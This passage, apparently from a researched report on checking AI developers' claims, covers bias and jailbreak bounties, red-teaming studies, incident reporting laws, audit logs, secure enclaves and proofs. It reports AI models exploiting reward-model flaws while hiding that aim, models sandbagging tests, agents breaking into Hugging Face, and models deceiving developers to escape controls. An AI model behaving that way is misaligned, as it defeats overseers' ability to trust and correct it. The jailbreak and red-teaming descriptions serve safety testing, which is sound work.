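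The League was more worried about who controls the findings. A few platforms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run most bounties and get their income from the companies being tested. Those companies can typically stop a researcher from publishing. The League wanted some guarantee that findings would be made public, and better protection for researchers who test a product without permission, as Buolamwini and Raji had done.

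It also called for fairer pay and a wider mix of participants. Bounties usually pay nothing for a flaw that someone else has already reported, so people may work for days without pay. Twitter had not rewarded the users who first complained about its cropping tool. It also did not publish the winners' scores, which made it hard for other companies to learn from its scoring system.

### Why few companies followed

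The research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. When Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024, they found five organisers, and Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool. They searched only in English, so they may have missed some.

| Year | Organiser | What participants did | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
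| 2021 | Twitter | Looked for harms in its cropping tool | $7,000 |
| 2022 | Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | Built models to label faces by skin tone, age group and perceived gender | $16,000 |
| 2024 | US Department of Defense | Looked for biased answers from an open-source language model | $24,000 |
| 2024 | Bugcrowd | Looks for bias in clients' models, in private | Vary by client |
| 2024 | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | Worked on language model outputs, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 per contest |

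People from Twitter's contest founded Bias Buccaneers, and Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, so much of this activity goes back to one team. Many of the tasks involved building a model or improving a dataset, which is useful but doesn't check any developer's claims.

The Defense Department's contest was closer to the original idea and required no coding. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model's output discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men.

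Companies have several reasons not to offer bias bounties. A bounty can look like an admission of bias, and it may bring in more reports than the staff can check. It could also reveal that the company needs to start again with new data, which costs far more than the prize.

Globus-Harris and colleagues have proposed a bounty design that would make judging and repair easier. A participant must identify a group of people for whom a model does badly and submit a better model for that group. The organiser checks the improvement on data that participants have not seen, then combines the two models automatically. The payment depends on the size of the group and of the improvement. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% for 2% of users reduces the overall error rate by 0.4 percentage points, and so does cutting it from 6% to 5% for 40% of users. If payment were based only on the overall reduction,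 both improvements would earn the same, although people in the small group had a far worse problem.

In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those that relied on algorithms alone. But the method can only find problems that appear in the available data. If the data include hardly anyone from a group, nobody can measure how badly the model performs for that group.

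### What AI companies pay for now

The leading developers have adopted bounties for safety more readily than bounties for bias. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems outside its ordinary security programme. It focuses on AI agents that outsiders could hijack or that could cause harm on their own, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and threats to accounts and the platform, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. Someone who reports a hijacked agent must be able to reproduce the problem at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500.

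Bias is not one of the three areas, but OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them. A report that a model gives worse career advice to women might not qualify, because there may be no single thing to fix. Brundage and colleagues had suggested paying for some reports of this kind.

The companies offer more money for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer every one of five dangerous biology questions. Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, through an invitation-only programme. In May 2025 it moved participants to another invitation-only programme, to test the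 filters around Claude Opus 4. Its top reward has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

These bounties are easier to judge than Twitter's contest because judges only have to check whether the model answers the five questions, not decide whether an insult to a small group matters more than an inconvenience to a large one. They are also less open. The forum post objects that OpenAI does not reveal which safety reports it has accepted or why, and that participants in the biology programme must have relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. If nobody wins the $25,000, the public learns little unless it knows how many capable people tried.

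### Red teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

A bounty pays only those who find something, while a red team is a chosen group usually paid for its time. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share a community of professional red teamers, partly so that smaller companies could afford good ones. They also warned that if every company used the same people and methods, the companies might all miss the same flaws and feel safer than they were.

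In early 2022, around the time of DALL-E 2's limited release, OpenAI invited more than 20 outside researchers to test the system, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's partners had done similar testing on GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI acknowledged in *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations* (2022) that DALL-E 2 tended to show white people and Western settings by default. It also followed stereotypes about jobs, showing builders as men and flight attendants as women.

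One tester told WIRED that all eight attempts with descriptions such as "a photo of an angry man" had produced men of colour. If men of colour and white men had been equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The sample is small, and the tester may have remembered the most striking attempts, but a red team can expose a problem with very little data.

Several testers told WIRED that they had urged OpenAI to release the system without the ability to make faces. OpenAI kept that ability, but at first it barred users from sharing realistic faces. In July 2022 it changed the system to show a more varied mix of people when a description didn't specify race or gender. Red teamers can report their findings to a company and recommend changes, but they have no power to delay a release.

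Anthropic ran a much larger study later that year. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from language models. After each conversation, the participants rated their own success. The models came in four types and three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters).

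| Type of model | Protection against harmful answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Size made little difference |
| Prompted | Text telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless | About as easy to attack as the plain model, at any size |
| Rejection sampling | Drafts 16 answers and offers the two that a second model rates least harmful | Hardest to attack at every size |
| Trained on human feedback | People's preferences between answers shape the model during training | Harder to attack as size increased |

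Only the models trained on human feedback became clearly harder to attack as they grew. This was encouraging because developers were planning much larger models, but three sizes are too few to establish that the trend would hold for them. The models with rejection sampling did best partly by evading questions, which counts as safe by this measure but makes a model less useful.

Some of the measurements were also unreliable, because people who reviewed the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. Roughly 50 participants made about 80% of the attempts, so the results depend heavily on what those 50 thought to try.

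Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found an effective type of attack that did not appear in the 38,961 attempts. Finding nothing therefore proves little, even after much effort. If one prompt in 100,000 would get a dangerous answer from a model, someone who tried 38,961 prompts at random would have a 68% chance of finding none of these prompts, but a single attacker who found one could use it repeatedly and pass it on.

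Red teams, like real attackers, don't choose prompts at random. Their attempts reflect their members' skill and imagination, so the rule of three does not apply, and there is no equivalent formula. One bad conversation refutes the claim "our model never gives dangerous advice". If a red team finds nothing, readers need to know who its members were, how long they had and what access the developer gave them.

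Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of human testers by automating red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out offensive replies. They found tens of thousands. Automated testing costs far less per attempt than human testing, but the classifier misses any harm it was not trained to recognise.

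Red teaming spread faster than bias bounties. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August about 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacker conference tested language models from eight companies. Humane Intelligence later used data from that event in its first bias bounty. An October 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red team results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers now routinely describe their red teaming in system cards.

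### The AI Incident Database

Brundage and colleagues defined incidents broadly, to include near misses. They proposed that a neutral organisation collect reports in confidence and remove the companies' names, so that companies would not get bad publicity for reporting their own failures. Researchers would then look for patterns in the anonymised reports.

The Partnership on AI had already begun a pilot, and it launched the AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020. Unlike the confidential scheme, the database relies on information that is already public. Anyone can submit a link to a report of harm, usually a news story, and editors then attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. For example, Incident 103, which covers the complaints about Twitter's cropping tool, contains five reports, including Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty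 white people* (2021).

The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new ones for 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI may have caused more harm in 2024, but people also used it more, journalists wrote more about it, and the editors may have found more of the coverage. Nobody knows how many times people used the systems involved, so the counts cannot give an accident rate.

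The reliance on news also affects which failures the database records. Anyone who posted a photograph on Twitter could see a bad crop, and the press covered the story for months. Patients whom a hospital algorithm ranked too low had no way to know, so an editor could not have added their case until Obermeyer and colleagues published it. The database probably misses many failures inside companies or in countries whose press its editors do not follow.

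A record of past incidents is still useful for showing that a certain kind of failure can happen. A hospital buying software can read about a similar product that failed and ask the seller what the new algorithm predicts. Companies sometimes share such lessons themselves, as Microsoft did after users got its Tay chatbot to post abuse in 2016, but usually after the public already knows about the failure.

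### Legal duties to report

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report some of the most serious incidents. Both laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year later. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two.

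| | AI Incident Database | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who wishes to | Frontier developers must | Frontier developers must |
| What they report | Any AI harm or near miss with a public source | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | None | 24 hours | 24 hours |
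| Who receives the report | The public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws can reveal failures that no journalist has heard about, but only a narrow range of them. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. An event that injures nobody, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, would probably count only if it involved such deception, and a biased hiring tool would not count.

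The public will not see most of what developers report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will instead publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. This is fairly close to the confidential scheme Brundage and colleagues had in mind, except that developers must take part.

Officials still need a way to learn what a company doesn't report. Employees are most likely to know, and SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The original RAISE Act also had protections, but New York removed them when it amended the law in March 2026.

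## Technical prototypes for checking claims

Even under the new reporting laws, officials depend largely on records that developers write themselves. Before trusting those records, an auditor would want to know whether anyone has altered them and whether they describe the system customers actually use. Brundage and colleagues proposed software and hardware methods for checking such things. By 2022, researchers had shown that many of these methods worked on small systems, and chip makers and standards bodies have since developed some of them much further.

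### Audit trails

Developers can start an audit trail before they write any code and add to it for as long as the system runs. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that developers could already record code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs. The table gives examples of what a log might contain at each stage.

| Stage | What the log could contain | A question it helps to answer |
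|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, safety requirements, names of the people who approved them | Did anyone foresee this use? |
| Data | Source and digital fingerprint of every file | Did customers' documents go into training? |
| Training | Code version, settings, order of the data, chip hours | Could someone else repeat this run? |
| Testing | Every test, including failed and abandoned ones | Did the company publish only its best result? |
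| Operation | Inputs, outputs, model version, human interventions | Which version made this decision? |

Other industries have kept such records for decades. Commercial aircraft carry recorders that store flight data every second for investigators to read after a crash. Many industries, including nuclear power, follow IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems. Under it, engineers should be able to trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and then to the test that checks it. For example, if a conventional machine has to stop when someone opens a guard, an inspector can trace that requirement to a few lines of code and a test result. A trained model has no specific lines of code for recognising a pedestrian, so an inspector has to trace the requirement through the training data and the tests.

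A developer's logs usually sit on its own servers, where it can rewrite them more easily than an airline can rewrite a flight recorder. Engineers can make later edits visible by chaining hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is always 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

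Suppose entry 41 reads "12 failures in 500 tests", and an employee later changes the 12 to a 2. The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. The employee can correct entry 42, but this changes entry 42's own hash, so the hash stored in entry 43 is now wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

A company that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every hash in seconds. To make such changes detectable, it could send the latest hash to an auditor each day. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if the company later rewrites an earlier entry, the log will no longer match the auditor's hash. In 2017, DeepMind proposed a similar log for hospital records, called Verifiable Data Audit. Chaining hashes cannot reveal an entry that was false when it was written, or a failed test that nobody logged.

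In 2020 no standard specified what an AI audit trail should contain. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since drafted one, which covers "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A vote on the draft closed in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the text had reached the final draft stage and a related European standard was open for comment, but neither was finished.

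Both standards are meant to help companies comply with Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. That requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying it along with other duties, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027 under the final amendment. Brundage and colleagues also wanted audit-trail standards to be free to read, but ISO usually charges for its standards.

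### Compute accounts

Auditors can look for unlogged work by comparing a developer's records with the amount of computing its chips could have done. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Making the prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³, operations.

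Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together, the chips can do about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. If the developer declares a single training run of 1 × 10²³ operations, that run accounts for less than 40% of the capacity. The remaining 1.6 × 10²³ operations would be enough for about half of GPT-3's training. There may be an ordinary explanation, but the auditor can now request the logs that would confirm it.

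The answer depends heavily on how many useful operations each chip is assumed to perform per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, so they rarely approach their advertised speeds. If the real rate was 4 × 10¹³ per second, the chips performed only about 1.04 × 10²³ operations in total, and the declared run accounts for nearly all of them. An auditor who guessed the rate could therefore accuse an honest company or clear a dishonest one.

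Brundage and colleagues described further complications. Chips can do more operations per second at lower numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation is not equivalent to a 64-bit operation. A developer may also start from a model someone else has trained and report only the training it added. The rule of thumb can also give wrong estimates for newer designs. For example, the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, so an auditor who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

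Because of these problems, Brundage and colleagues did not want to make detailed accounts compulsory, and they left open who should see them. They were more hopeful about cloud companies, since even large AI laboratories rented much of their computing power from them. A cloud provider's bill gives an auditor a second record, one the developer did not write, but it doesn't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

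Precise counting matters more now that laws in California and New York have a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. A developer near the threshold could be above or below it depending on how it counts. The 1,000 chips in the example would take over 30 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 of them would take less than four months.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

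An auditor may be satisfied with a developer's records and still not know what is running on its servers. A secure enclave encrypts the memory it uses, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. Through a process called remote attestation, people elsewhere can check which program is running there:

- The developer gives the auditor the program, and the auditor reads it and calculates its hash.
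- When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key, which it can trace back to the manufacturer.
- The auditor checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
- If they match, customers can send data in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.

If the hash covers the model as well as the program, the auditor can also confirm that customers are using the version the auditor tested.

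Before 2020, researchers had demonstrated machine learning inside secure enclaves mainly on ordinary processors. Hynes, Cheng and Song's *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (2018) presented Myelin, a system that could let several hospitals train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records. In a test on 50,000 small images, each pass through the images took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave on an Intel processor, compared with 12.3 minutes without protection. The finished model was 90.8% accurate with protection and 92.4% without it.

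Brundage and colleagues quoted these figures to illustrate the drawbacks of using an enclave, but the loss of accuracy came from statistical noise that Myelin added to protect individual records. When Hynes and colleagues left out the noise, the model trained in the enclave also reached 92.4%. The noise reduced the accuracy of a second, simpler model more, from 89.5% to 84.4%.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is trustworthy, so someone still has to read its code. Myelin's core software had about 1,500 lines of code, while Hynes and colleagues estimated that a more obvious design would have required auditors to trust over 100,000. Users also had to trust Intel, which controlled the keys, and the team called this "a strong assumption". Attackers outside an enclave can sometimes infer secrets by timing its operations, so Myelin used versions whose pattern of memory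 use did not depend on the data.

In 2020 specialised AI chips had no enclaves. NVIDIA now advertises enclaves and attestation on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips (*Confidential AI Solutions*). Its newest system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of processors and was due to begin shipping in autumn 2026. NVIDIA (2026) named eleven cloud providers adopting its confidential computing technology, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

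The performance overhead of confidential computing varies with the hardware and even more with the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured it on a Hopper chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on a newer machine with confidential computing on and off.

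| Chip | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Running two language models | 17.7% and 21.1% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Running language models, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Running language models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid found that the chips calculated just as fast with protection on, but encrypting the commands and data that pass between processors caused delays. In one test, a program that sent 181 separate commands at each step ran 2.4 times slower under protection, but only 4% slower when they bundled the commands. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may benefit if customers think the slowdown is small. NVIDIA reports similar results, though it sells the chips. The researchers measured only speed and did not test whether an attacker could break in.

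Cloud customers mostly use confidential computing to hide their data from the company that owns the machines. An auditor could also use it to check a developer's claims, but attestation covers only the machines that the developer lets the auditor examine. The protection also hides information from auditors. NVIDIA's chips turn off detailed performance tracing in confidential mode to prevent leaks, so an auditor would need the program inside the enclave to keep its own logs.

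### Privacy methods

Randomised response lets statisticians collect sensitive information without knowing any individual's true answer. In a survey asking people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, for example, each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

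Let *p* be the true share of cheats. Half of the respondents answer truthfully, and a quarter say "yes" because of the second coin, so the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 40% say "yes", then *p*/2 is 15%, and the true rate is 30%. Nobody can tell for certain whether a particular person cheated, but a "yes" raises the probability from 30% to 56%.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, whereas direct and honest answers would give a margin of about 3. A researcher would need four to five times as many respondents to match that smaller margin.

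Differential privacy applies this idea to larger calculations. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e* to the power ε. In the coin survey, a cheat says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25%, a ratio of three, so ε is about 1.1. Hynes and colleagues trained Myelin's models with ε set to 4, which allows a ratio of about 55. They also allowed a one in 100,000 probability that the limit would not hold.

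Two developers could therefore both truthfully say that they use differential privacy while giving people very different protection. To make the claim verifiable, each has to publish its ε and explain what counts as one record. An auditor can then check that the training code limits how much each example changes the model and adds the right amount of noise. If the code runs in an enclave, attestation can show that the developer used the same code the auditor inspected.

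Other methods protect against different threats, and developers often need to combine several of them.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only changes to the model | The model may memorise some of the data and reveal it later |
| Differential privacy | Noise hides each person's contribution | Thieves can still copy the model |
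| Encrypted computation | A computer runs the model without ever decrypting the data | It is slow |

Brundage and colleagues saw a use for encrypted computation in auditing, because a developer could let outsiders test a sensitive model without revealing it. The main obstacle was speed. When Hynes and colleagues compared Gazelle, a cryptographic system, with the enclave-based Myelin on the same image task, Gazelle classified 0.08 pictures a second and Myelin classified 1,111, about 14,000 times as many. Cryptographers have made progress since then, but the gap explains why developers who need privacy for a large model tend to consider enclaves first.

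### Proofs about training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed that a developer save a record during training, which someone else can partly replay, to prove that it trained a model on a certain set of data. They meant the record to help settle disputes over who owns a model and to check the work of a hired computing company, but *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes that a regulator could also use it.

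The developer regularly saves the model's parameters, along with a list of the data used since the last save, signatures of that data, and the training settings. The verifier picks a saved model, repeats the next stretch of training on the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved model. The two rarely match exactly because chips round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any difference below a set tolerance.

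The verifier can repeat a random sample of the run. Suppose the log has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 50 of them, using about 5% of the original computation. If the developer faked 100 stretches, the chance of missing all of them is about half a percent. If it faked only ten, perhaps to hide a small amount of forbidden data, the chance is about 60%. The method also requires storage for saved copies of the model. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and 1,000 copies take up 350 terabytes.

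Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that a dishonest developer could forge these records.

### Proofs about outputs

Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, are a stronger way to check what a finished model does. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code much like a hash that ties the developer to one set of parameters. It then rewrites the model's calculations as a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed parameters, the input and the output satisfy all of them. Anyone can check this proof, which is usually short.

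Researchers had done this for small models before 2022. Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, were the first to do it for a model that classifies images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs widely used to test image recognition. They also designed a procedure for checking claims about accuracy, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes clearly:

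- The developer commits to its model, and the customer commits to a set of test cases.
- Both put down a deposit.
- The customer reveals the test cases.
- The developer has to prove that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy on them. If it can't or won't, it loses its deposit. If it succeeds, the customer pays for the service.

Because the developer commits to its model before seeing the questions, it cannot tune the model to the test. The customer also cannot swap in harder questions after committing to a set. IBM could have used such a test to prove the accuracy of its new gender classifier without revealing the model, and Buolamwini and Raji could have kept their photographs secret until IBM had committed to it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes the core of the design as sound and reports that the paper's own attacks, which forge data, did not work against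 it.

The main drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists several systems built for language models, including zkLLM. In 2024 its developers reported that it could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Without a proof, a run like that takes seconds at most. At that speed, proving a 1,000-question test would take one chip about ten days, which an auditor might accept. But a company with millions of customers could not offer a proof with every answer, and leading models are much larger than the one in this test.

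A valid proof also covers only the committed model's answers on the test. Unless the developer proves that at least some of the answers it gives to customers come from the same model, it could pass the test with one model and sell another.

### Interpretability and the search for hidden objectives

All of these methods can establish that a developer ran the model it said it ran, but not why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by examining the model's internal workings.

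Brundage and colleagues wrote that an explanation of a model must be understandable to people and reflect what the model really does. The second requirement is much harder to check, because researchers usually have no independent knowledge of a model's workings to compare the explanation with. A clear but wrong explanation could make an audit worse by giving people unwarranted confidence in the system. By 2020, researchers had made the most progress in explaining single decisions by image classifiers, for example by marking the parts of a picture that influenced the result.

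*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how Anthropic trained a language model to have a secret aim and then asked teams of researchers to find it. Because Anthropic had chosen the aim, it could check the teams' answers. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers gave the model documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned the general aim. It had also learned not to admit this aim when asked.

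Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams tried to elicit revealing behaviour from the model, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that often match recognisable concepts. Since these teams had both the data and the parameters, the experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed. A team with the data alone might have done just as well. The experiment also had only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team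 with the least access.

Even so, the result supports auditors who ask for more access than a customer has, and it is some of the best evidence that an audit can uncover a model's hidden aim. But Anthropic had used a great deal of training data to instill the objective, and the teams knew there was something to find. In a real audit, the aim may have arisen by accident or may not exist.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reported a less encouraging result from a similar contest. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, as a model might to hide a dangerous ability. A second team could not reliably tell these models from the honest ones, even when it could examine their internal activity, so an auditor with full access may still reach the wrong answer.

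### Computing power for academics

Most of these checks need a lot of computing power, and universities have far less than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to pay for more, so that researchers with no financial stake in the results could run their own copies of large models, test them automatically for faults, and check claims about how much compute a project had used. They thought industry donations were too unreliable because a company might cut them when business was bad.

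At 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, repeating GPT-3's training would take roughly 875,000 hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.75 million, which a large academic grant could cover. Training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $560 million at the same hourly price. Newer chips do more work for the money, but few universities could afford to repeat the training of a leading model even at a tenth of that cost. Testing a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper, provided the developer releases it or grants access.

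The largest American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing power, data and models. Its pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but that the government is making the programme permanent. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre.

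The award is $7 million a year. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the money is for operations, management and coordination, not research or new infrastructure. Government agencies, universities and companies provide the computing power. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a separate $100 million programme will set up regional computing hubs, starting with ten.

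NAIRR is larger and more lasting than anything American academics had in 2020, but its purpose is broader than the one Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Its goals include scientific discovery and workforce training as well as work on interpretability, security and trust, so a researcher who wants to check a company's claims has to compete for computing time with biologists and materials scientists. It also depends partly on the industry those researchers would be checking. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies.

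## Surveys of auditors and lessons from other industries

Researchers wanted to know who should audit AI developers, what the auditors should be allowed to see and who should pay. By 2022, they had looked for answers among people who already audited AI systems and in industries that had worked with auditors for decades. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

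### What auditors said in 2022

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They held ten interviews with leading figures, including O'Neil of ORCAA and Polli of pymetrics, then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Many of the others were researchers or advocates, and only three respondents were regulators.

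| Question | Replies |
|---|---|
| Should the law require audits? | 53% said yes for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all AI systems |
| Should the law require companies to disclose the results? | 42% wanted full disclosure, 39% key figures only |
| Should the law define what an audit is? | 47% wanted a definition, 53% only standards and guidelines |
| Should one agency oversee audits? | 73% preferred several agencies, each covering its own field |

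Respondents also ranked 13 possible policies. Their top three, in order, were compulsory audits, telling people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and a system for reporting harm. Formal accreditation of auditors came near the bottom, with 75 people ranking it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggested considering accreditation anyway, because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous.

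Auditors often did not follow the practices they recommended. Most said they supported publishing results, but of 43 auditors asked for a link to their methods, seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. O'Neil said that clients "simply won't hire me" if she demanded disclosure. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two could point to documents showing that they had done so. An internal auditor at a social media company described design workshops that had never led to a change in a model or its data.

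Auditors also had little power over the companies they examined. Four in five had recommended changes that a company did not make, and 28 of 43 had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

The survey is a poor guide to what the public or the industry wants. Even if all 438 people received it, only about a third replied, and they were probably the ones who cared most. Some of them would earn more if the law required companies to buy audits, so the 95% support for a legal requirement is not surprising. The paper sometimes attributes that figure to auditors, but it describes all 152 respondents. Ninety of them were in the United States, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. Comparisons between types of auditor rest on very small groups, since 12 respondents had done internal audits and 11 had done audits with no contract. The answers about respondents'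 own work are more useful, particularly the unflattering ones, because auditors had little reason to exaggerate how rarely they published.

### Proposals from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. All 13 gave auditors access to confidential information. In six of the third-party schemes, the audited company chose and paid the auditor, who had to be accredited. AI auditors in 2022 had no guaranteed access and no accreditation scheme.

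The paper proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, partly to help regulators decide what to audit. US regulators already use such reports to spot dangerous drugs and medical devices, and one study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But some people are less willing to complain than others. People in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone would tend to neglect those neighbourhoods. People also can't complain about an algorithm they have never heard of, so Raji and colleagues wanted organisations to disclose which algorithms they use.

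To keep auditors independent, the paper proposed an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. An AI board could discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also saw benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Their evidence included car emissions tests, where drivers who can choose a testing station favour lenient ones. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors might prevent that, but each new auditor has to learn the business, and research on rotation has had mixed results.

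The evidence for training auditors is stronger than the evidence for licensing them. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. Studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did little for quality. Raji and colleagues therefore preferred accreditation by a professional body, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. An accredited auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose the credential.

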